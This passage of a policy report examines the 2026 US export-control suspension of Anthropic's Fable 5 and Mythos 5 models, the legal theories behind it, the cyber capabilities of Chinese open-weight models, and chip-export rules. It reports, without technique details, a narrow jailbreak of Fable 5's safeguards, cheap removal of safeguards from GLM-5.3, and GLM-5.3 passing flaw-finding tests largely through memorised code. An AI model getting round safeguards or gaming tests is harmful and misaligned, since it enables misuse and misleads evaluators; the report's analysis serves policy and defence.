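
Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said that government testers, outside organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It described Amazon's jailbreak as narrow and said it had exposed a few minor, known software flaws. The company said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of this jailbreak, and nobody had told it of one that led to a harmful result. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a weakness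 like this, no frontier developer could release anything.

After two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but the company had not mentioned this in its first statement. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration.

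This is fairly strong evidence that the jailbreak had not yet given anyone a new weapon. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could repeat it. The evidence doesn't fully answer the government's concern, though. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards within days of the launch, and officials could reasonably worry that someone else would soon find a more serious one.

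But the same worry applies to any capable model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with similar hacking abilities. Some observers therefore suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by writing that events had vindicated his department's decision to expel the company. His remark doesn't show why Lutnick, who ran a different department, sent the letter.

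The government may have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

Hoefer argues that Anthropic and the government were also using different standards. Anthropic asked how much Fable 5 added to what an attacker could already do with other tools. By that standard, restricting a model whose abilities are widely available achieves little. The government may instead have asked whether the model had a dangerous ability at all. That standard is easier to apply, because officials don't have to track every competing model, and it lets them act before an ability has spread too far to contain. But it would cover nearly every frontier model. Commerce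 has never said which standard it used.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, it is less clear why the models had to go offline within hours.

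The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Some of this continued existing work. But the June order only allowed officials to request such promises, and they obtained these during a mandatory suspension.

### From statute to letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817 (*Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*), which covers such technologies when they are essential to national security. In the first of the section's two stages, the President must run a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify these technologies. The agencies must consider how a control would affect development in the United States and whether it would slow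 the technology's spread abroad, and the process must include a public comment period.

In the second stage, Commerce controls exports of the technologies the agencies have identified. It can publish a regulation, or act sooner through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (official text, GovInfo).

Read literally, this power covers only technologies that have gone through the first stage. There is no public evidence that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, and three days would have been too short for public comment on these particular models. Commerce could reply that an interim control is useless if officials must wait months to impose it. But "interim" could equally describe the time between identifying a technology and publishing the full regulation.

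The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, such as an army's intelligence service, in certain countries. Those countries include China and Russia but not Canada or Japan. Mayer Brown found that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using this section against every foreign person.

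An "is informed" letter takes its name from the wording of rules under which an exporter needs a licence once BIS informs it of the requirement. These letters are normally confidential. BIS has often used them for advanced chips. In August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and published a general rule that October.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the earlier chip letters usually concerned dealings with specific parties that might be involved in weapons programmes. A chipmaker that receives such a letter can check its orders and stop shipments to those customers. The letter to Anthropic covered anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they lived.

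The letter applied to four kinds of transfer: sending the models out of the United States, sending them from one foreign country to another, transferring them within a foreign country, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. The last is a deemed export, because section 734.13(b) treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

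### An engineer in Texas

Suppose a software engineer in Austin is an Indian citizen on a work visa. Her employer, an American trucking company, has an internal tool for checking code. She pastes in a program, the tool sends it to Fable 5 through the company's API account, and the model's answer appears on her screen.

If using the model counts as a release, Anthropic has exported Fable 5 to India and would need a licence, even though the engineer, her employer and (we assume) the server are all in the United States. Her colleague is a permanent resident, so Anthropic would not need a licence for him to send the same code. If she took her laptop home to Bangalore for a month, her requests from there might count as ordinary exports.

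She may not know that she is using Fable 5. The National Law Review warned companies that some internal tools automatically adopt a developer's newest model, and advised them to trace every program that might call one of the two models. If an AI agent sends requests overnight and delivers the results to a team of Americans and foreigners, it isn't clear who has received the export, or when.

Anthropic would have had even more trouble applying the rule than her employer. It can see that a request comes from the haulage company's account, but not who typed it. A payment card doesn't show citizenship, and a network address gives at most a rough location. Anthropic could have asked customers to certify their users' nationality, but it couldn't have done that in one evening.

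Mistakes could also have been expensive, because ECRA lets the government impose a civil penalty of more than $300,000 for a single violation, even an unintentional one. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, even a filter that caught 99 per cent of foreign users could have allowed a great many violations. Switching the models off for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

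Reddie notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic, since it made the order's effects impossible to ignore. The practical problem was still real, and Commerce avoided it in its second letter by approving named organisations together with their foreign employees. Anthropic could apply that rule because a developer usually knows which organisation holds an account. This worked for Mythos 5, which had a small number of vetted users, but no annex could have listed all the users of Fable 5.

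### Is an answer an export?

Whether the engineer received an export when the model answered her depends on what the government was controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, particular answers, and any access to the running model.

Weights fit the law best because they are a file that contains the technology itself, but API customers such as the engineer never receive them. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees might have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

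A control on particular answers would affect some customers. The EAR's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use controlled equipment and software, some of which can be used for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave the engineer such information, its answer might be an export in the same way as an email from an American expert. Most of her requests would be unaffected. BIS's controls on technology for intrusion software also exempt vulnerability disclosure, so they would not cover every answer about a security flaw.

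Lutnick's letter doesn't fit this theory well. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, observes that he restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers might help someone build. To justify a complete ban on these grounds, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

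The letter makes most sense as a control on access, but that theory has the weakest support in the regulations. The EAR define a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an exchange of either in speech or writing. The engineer sees text the model produced, but nothing about how the model is built. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything.

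BIS had taken the same view of cloud computing in its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing power sells the user a service and does not send any goods, software or technology. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and according to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on the BIS website when the bureau applied the opposite view to Anthropic.

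Commerce could answer that older cloud services are a poor comparison. A company that rents a server supplies its own software and expertise, whereas the engineer using Anthropic's model relies on abilities that Anthropic spent a great deal of money to create. The distinction makes sense for security, because a foreign intelligence service trying to break into a network gets much the same help whether it owns the model or rents it. But the regulations control transfers of items and don't mention access to an ability.

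Commerce could also argue that access may gradually amount to a transfer if a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay disputes this by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code that programmers write and read. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a controlled release just because they can be used for distillation.

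This comparison is persuasive for someone like the engineer, whose few requests would be useless for training a competing model, but less so for a network of accounts that collects millions of answers. Commerce could have aimed a narrower order at such networks, but even that would face the problem that a distilled model is a new model, and nobody has sent the original abroad.

| What the government would control | The Texas engineer | Main weakness |
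|---|---|---|
| The weights | Unaffected, because she never receives them | Leaves ordinary customers free to use the model |
| Particular answers | Affected only if an answer contains controlled technology | Lutnick named no such technology |
| Any use of the model | Barred without a licence | BIS had long treated remote use as a service |

Unlike some other export lawyers, Loveless finds the government's position persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a cautious official would stop a possible export first and settle the technical facts later. This is a good defence of acting quickly, but it assumes that access was an export, which is the point in dispute.

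The Harvard essay also considers whether the administration could have used IEEPA, the sanctions statute under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of IEEPA to control "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved in January 2026 but which had not become law by mid-November. Critics of the letter argue that the House would not have needed to pass the bill if BIS already had the power. The vote is some evidence for their view, but it is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

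In its November 2026 rule on advanced chips, BIS restricted foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The licence requirement applies to chips that have been physically exported, so it has a firmer legal basis than a rule about answers from a server in the United States. Even so, WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The rule shows that BIS now takes a broader view of remote access than it did in 2014, but it doesn't settle whether using a model is an export.

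### Congress, the court and other developers

On 18 June, while both models were still offline, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The representatives asked what evidence pointed to military-intelligence use, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what the company would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether Commerce had followed the process for identifying emerging technologies. The letter took no position on whether the models were dangerous.

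They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave some answers in July before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and indicated that CAISI was the part of Commerce that assessed models. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House.

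Kessler also said that no other department had formally reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but he said that "is informed" letters need not go through the same process. That may be right for the rule on military-intelligence users, but it is harder to accept for § 4817, under which several agencies identify a technology before Commerce controls it.

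A court might have decided the issue. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Californian maker of software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians in Canada. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case.

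Apart from the question of exports, Legion could not have won just by showing that an official acted unreasonably, because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. Legion had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. It dropped the case once the controls ended, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Short orders are hard to test in court because the harmed customer regains access before a judge can rule.

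By early December 2026, no similar letter to another AI developer had become public. BIS may have sent others, since the letters are normally confidential, but a second worldwide shutdown would be hard to hide.

The power may affect companies even if BIS never sends another letter. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the release as GPT-5.6. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products for two weeks. In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the procedure in the executive order.

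### What the letter could not reach

The June letter took effect faster than any other federal measure against the spread of AI models. Commerce acted three days after the launch, and Anthropic complied within hours, though it disagreed with the order. A statute would have taken months at least. If Fable 5 had given attackers a serious new capability, that speed might have mattered a great deal, and the order's legal defects would have seemed less important.

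Commerce could have acted quickly and still published its reasons soon afterwards, leaving out the technical details of the jailbreak. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. Other developers therefore can't tell which abilities or weaknesses would bring them a similar letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the models of concern in a temporary category that the EAR already provide for newly controlled items. This would give every developer the same warning and still allow fairly quick action.

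Even if a jailbreak were published, nationality would be a poor test of who might misuse it, because an American criminal can type the same words as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by citizenship, it could have complied fully while keeping Fable 5 running for every American and leaving the jailbreak unfixed. The foreign security researchers best placed to help fix it would have lost access. An order to fix the safeguard, or to suspend only the affected functions, would have addressed the danger more directly, but export-control law has no obvious way to require either.

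The letter also could not affect models that other companies had already released. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. In mid-June, when Fable 5 was offline or about to be, another Chinese developer, Z.AI, released the weights of GLM-5.2, which CAISI called "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time. Anyone in the world could download it, and BIS could not prevent that by sending a letter.

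## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because every request to the model went through the company's servers. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model this way. Governments can try to influence its release, limit the chips people need to run it, refuse to use it, or prepare for attacks by people who use it.

### No account to close

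People who run a downloaded copy of a model have no account that the developer can monitor or close, and they can cheaply remove the model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3, Z.AI's latest model, at a few thousand dollars of computing. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

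Nobody has a list of who holds a copy, either. A hosting site may count downloads, but one person can download a file ten times or pass it to a hundred others. People also adapt models, rename them and build them into other products, so a company may be running one of these models without knowing it.

### How far behind are open models?

Closed models have so far been better at hacking than open ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how much time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs each open model with the closed model that had done about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

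They used 70 short exercises, each testing one skill, such as reverse engineering. Eighteen were suitable for a technically trained person with little security experience, while the hardest eight would normally require someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

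The researchers also ran both open models ten times through The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network that Mythos Preview had completed in April. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI used these comparisons to estimate a lag of four to seven months. In unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months.

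The range describes only the best open model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models for hacking. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the exercise results because it has fewer networks. It also didn't adapt its testing setup to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

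American testers at CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, but they compared its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. CAISI had earlier put V4-Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Open models therefore seem closer to the frontier in hacking than in other abilities.

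AISI warned that its estimate could not show whether open models would soon match the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 is partial evidence on that question. On 14 August, Z.AI said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

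Z.AI claimed that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent against 83.8 per cent on one benchmark. But it was much worse at exploiting them, completing 130 tasks in a six-hour test compared with 247 for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

GLM-5.3 looked closer to the frontier in Anthropic's own tests, partly because they compared it with the older Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. In another experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and $20.40 in API fees.

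Both companies have an interest in a strong result, Z.AI because it wants customers and Anthropic because it sells closed models and wants governments to test powerful open ones. CAISI's evaluation is therefore a useful check. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier across several cyber benchmarks. AISI had found roughly the same lag for GLM-5.2 on its short exercises, so open models have advanced about as fast as the frontier but have probably not caught up with it.

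The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a different test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and tested whether GLM-5.3 could find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorised the original program can detect what has changed without working out why the change is dangerous. Tests based on public code may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do on software it has never seen. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this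 affects comparisons between models less.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that officials should look at what Chinese systems can do as well as how far they are behind the frontier. This makes sense, because if the frontier moves quickly, a model four months behind it today may be much more dangerous than one that was two months behind a year ago. The lag is also a poor guide to which models a criminal can choose from, because CAISI's comparison included American models that only vetted users could get, while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

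### The South Korean bank breaches

It is harder to establish how much criminals already use open models in serious attacks. In a November 2026 report, two House committees cited South Korea as a warning. They stated as fact that attackers breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner relied on public reports for information about the attacker's methods. According to those reports, the attacker used an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, which normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission to check its defences. The tool came from China and ran on a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download an open-source tool, so none of this reveals the attacker's nationality or employer.

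Where the model was running also matters, because DeepSeek both sells API access and publishes its weights. If the attacker used the API, DeepSeek could have closed the account and might still have records of the requests. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, the case would be a clearer example of the danger of open weights.

Even if the attackers used a model, that also wouldn't prove that the attacks depended on it. Even V4-Pro did fairly poorly on AISI's simulated network, which had no active defenders. If a DeepSeek model was enough to get into large banks, those banks may have had weaknesses that a competent hacker could have exploited anyway. The model might still have helped by letting one attacker work on several banks at once.

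### What the House committees found

The committees mainly investigated American companies that build Chinese models into their products. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, describes that committee's joint inquiry with the Homeland Security Committee. The inquiry began in April 2026 with letters to companies and ended with a report on 20 November by the two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino. Investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor programming tool. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, federal agencies and academics.

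The committees' first finding is that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely. Their evidence includes figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of the tokens in American requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such data could greatly understate real use because it leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. It could also overstate the Chinese share, because it leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

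The committees also found that Chinese models are popular because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token, they found, though the difference varies greatly between models. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Uren points out that the committees didn't work out what it costs a company to host a model itself.

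The three companies used the models for ordinary commercial work. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere built its Composer 2 programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The committees also found that much of China's progress relies on distillation, and that American data-labelling firms supply further training data. They described open release as a deliberate strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, broadly agreed, and said that companies and utilities would ignore security problems to save money (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

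Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Rural American carriers kept buying that equipment after official warnings, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The chairmen argue that models are even harder to trace.

A downloaded model creates less dependence in another respect, though, because its maker can't alter it remotely or withdraw it. A company can keep using the version it has while it looks for a replacement. Dependence is a greater risk with later versions. The committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's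 *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The evidence is weakest for the final finding, that Chinese models may have security problems that ordinary tests miss. The committees did not establish that the three companies' use of the models caused a cyberattack or a leak, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have flaws that are hard to find. DoorDash told the committees that it treated all output from its models as untrusted and used several overlapping safeguards, which are sensible precautions for a model from any country.

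### Keeping Chinese models out of government

The committees made twelve recommendations, including a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and in work under federal contracts. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems in an order made public in October. The committees also recommended removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and barring recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. The China FIREWALL Act contains a similar procurement ban.

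Such bans are difficult to apply to models that other companies have adapted. A programmer working on a federal contract might use Composer 2, an American product built on a Chinese model. A ban on buying from Chinese companies would not cover it. A ban on everything derived from a Chinese model would, but only if the contractor knew where the underlying model came from. The committees therefore want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components in a system, though the list's accuracy would depend on the suppliers who filled it in.

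A ban on government use makes most sense for Chinese companies' own hosted services, because using them sends government data to those companies. An agency that runs a downloaded Chinese model on an isolated American server doesn't send them its data, though it still has to consider hidden flaws in the model. Banning agencies from either use doesn't limit what a rival state or a criminal can do with the same model.

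### The case for open models

The benefits that NTIA described in 2024 still apply, and low prices have made open models more attractive. American executives such as Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase have publicly recommended Chinese models to cut costs, according to Slashdot. Cheap open models also press developers of closed models to lower their prices. Researchers benefit too, because some safety experiments, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team, require direct access to the weights.

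After the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reliability became a stronger reason for America's allies to use downloadable models, because the Commerce Department couldn't have taken a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 from them.

Open models can also help defenders. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with a closed model, so defenders don't necessarily need open weights to find them. But Anthropic chose those partners, and a volunteer who maintains a small program may not get the same access.

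Opponents of restrictions also argue that Washington can't control foreign releases. If Congress banned American companies from publishing weights, criminals could still download GLM-5.3, while American researchers and businesses would lose a domestic alternative. This objection is persuasive as long as Chinese open models are better than those from Meta, Nvidia and other American companies, as Uren thinks they are. It would be weaker if an American developer were about to publish a model much more dangerous than any existing open one.

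To close that gap, the committees propose a national open-weight programme that would give American developers public computing power, shared facilities for testing models and a federal market for their products. It would also give them lawful access to frontier models' answers for training, which is in effect permitted distillation. Uren welcomes the programme but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against sharing their answers. Another bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

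These proposals would help American companies compete, but they might make criminal misuse easier. Criminals can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and if the programme succeeded, the best free model would be more capable than it is now. The government could reduce this risk by testing the models it funds before release and withholding any that are too good at hacking, but the models it did release would then be less useful to defenders.

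### Computing power as an indirect limit

Anyone who downloads a large model still needs chips to run it, and its developer needs many more to train the next one. The United States can influence the supply considerably because American companies design most of the best AI chips. BIS has restricted sales of those chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries.

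On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule against this, written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, shortly after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

An exporter selling advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, needs a licence if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. The exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking, because it must keep records of how the centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to the National Law Review (2026).

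The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If the Malaysian centre later takes on a Chinese customer and passes the limit, it will need a licence itself. Centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

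#### What the threshold allows

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824. The limit is therefore equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

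The table shows what 750 H100s could do. The training times assume the chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, except for DeepSeek-V3, whose time is based on the chip-hours its developer reported using.

| Task | Computing needed | Result with 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Run GLM-5.2 | About 16 chips per copy | About 46 copies at once |
| Train a medium-sized student model on 800,000 copied answers | 1.7 × 10^21 operations | About an hour and a half |
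| Repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million chip-hours | About five months |
| Train a model with as much computing as GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 operations | Just over two years |
| Reach the threshold of the 2023 order and the Diffusion Rule | 10^26 operations | Nearly eleven years |

The figure for GLM-5.2 follows from its size. The model has 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. At one byte each, they take up 753 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten chips would barely hold them, while two standard servers with eight chips each leave enough memory to run the model. One copy can handle many requests at a time, so 46 copies could probably serve thousands of users.

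By a common rule of thumb, training the student model takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 4 billion tokens of answers averaging 5,000 tokens each, would need 6 × 70 billion × 4 billion operations, or about 1.7 × 10^21. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use copied answers to improve a model while staying far below the limit.

The rule would be a much greater obstacle to training a new frontier model from scratch. To reach 10^26 operations in 100 days, a laboratory would need about 29,000 H100s working together. It could rent 700 in each of forty separate data centres, but if the centres pooled their chips for one training run, they would count as "linked" and BIS would add them together. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on how it adds centres together.

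Running a finished model doesn't require chips to work together as closely, because each copy can run separately. A company could spread copies across unconnected data centres and stay below the limit in each. The rule is therefore better at slowing the development of the next generation of Chinese models than at limiting the use of existing ones.

#### States and criminals

A state may want to run thousands of AI agents against foreign networks, analyse huge amounts of intercepted communications and train new models at the same time. Restricting its companies' access to chips can make this slower and more expensive, but the state can use Chinese-made chips or buy American ones illegally. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes legal and illegal ways China obtains AI technology. BIS tried to make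 diversion harder by also requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts recipients with American parent companies if the supplier reports the shipments monthly.

To run one copy of GLM-5.2, a criminal needs 16 chips, about 2 per cent of the limit. At the $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek assumed when it estimated V3's training cost, renting them would cost $32 an hour. The $10,000 that RAND allows for a professional hacker's operation would then last about thirteen days. Many attacks would need less, because smaller models run on fewer chips and other companies sell access to open models by the token. The new rule doesn't cover criminals in Seoul or Chicago, and any threshold low enough to stop them would also require ordinary businesses to get licences.

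### The chip bills in Congress

Three bills would tighten the controls further. Eastland reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to add them to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text, so the details of the three bills could still change, and both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, though last year Nvidia and the White House got a chip measure removed from it.

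The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation (which includes the B200) to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Trump administration has allowed some sales of the H200, from the generation before Blackwell, but Nvidia says it has stopped these sales. The act's provisions on remote access to chips in foreign data centres could also give BIS firmer authority for its November rule, which WilmerHale doubts existing law fully supports. Like the rule, the act would mostly affect states and large companies.

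The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking, or another way of monitoring inventory, for advanced chips sent abroad. If a chip sold to a Malaysian company turned up in China, officials would be more likely to find out. Tracking would do nothing about remote use, because the chips stay where they are while the customer uses them from another country. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But that week Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud customers to adopt its own software, which can locate chips for government audits.

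The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies, then apply controls to foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have stopped these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators changed this to a licence requirement. The act could limit how many advanced chips China makes for itself, which matters more as other controls cut off its imports. This would probably take years, and would be unlikely to affect a criminal renting 16 chips.

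### Preparing for attacks

The most useful measure against criminals is to repair software before they can attack it with an open model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and a model with similar results in some of its tests was due for public release around 28 August. Defenders with early access therefore had less than five months to find and fix flaws. AISI's estimates suggest they will have about the same amount of time after the next large advance, or less if the lag continues to shrink.

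Project Glasswing and the voluntary federal review can help defenders use that time. The House committees also want a dedicated channel for intelligence on AI threats. CISA would coordinate reports of AI-related incidents, and an independent board would investigate the most serious ones. If South Korea's banks had reported quickly to a coordinating body like this, it might have warned other banks about the attacker's methods within days.

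Earlier testing of open models could give defenders more time. The White House's framework doesn't cover these models, and CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after anyone could download it. But Z.AI's two-week delay shows that even a foreign developer may sometimes wait voluntarily. If the developer shared its findings with software maintainers during such a delay, the maintainers could fix some of the flaws before the model's release made them easier to exploit.

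## What happened in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

People usually download open-weight models from a hosting site, and Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known one. Developers publish models and datasets there, and others download them, adapt them and often upload the results. Companies can also store private models and data on the site.

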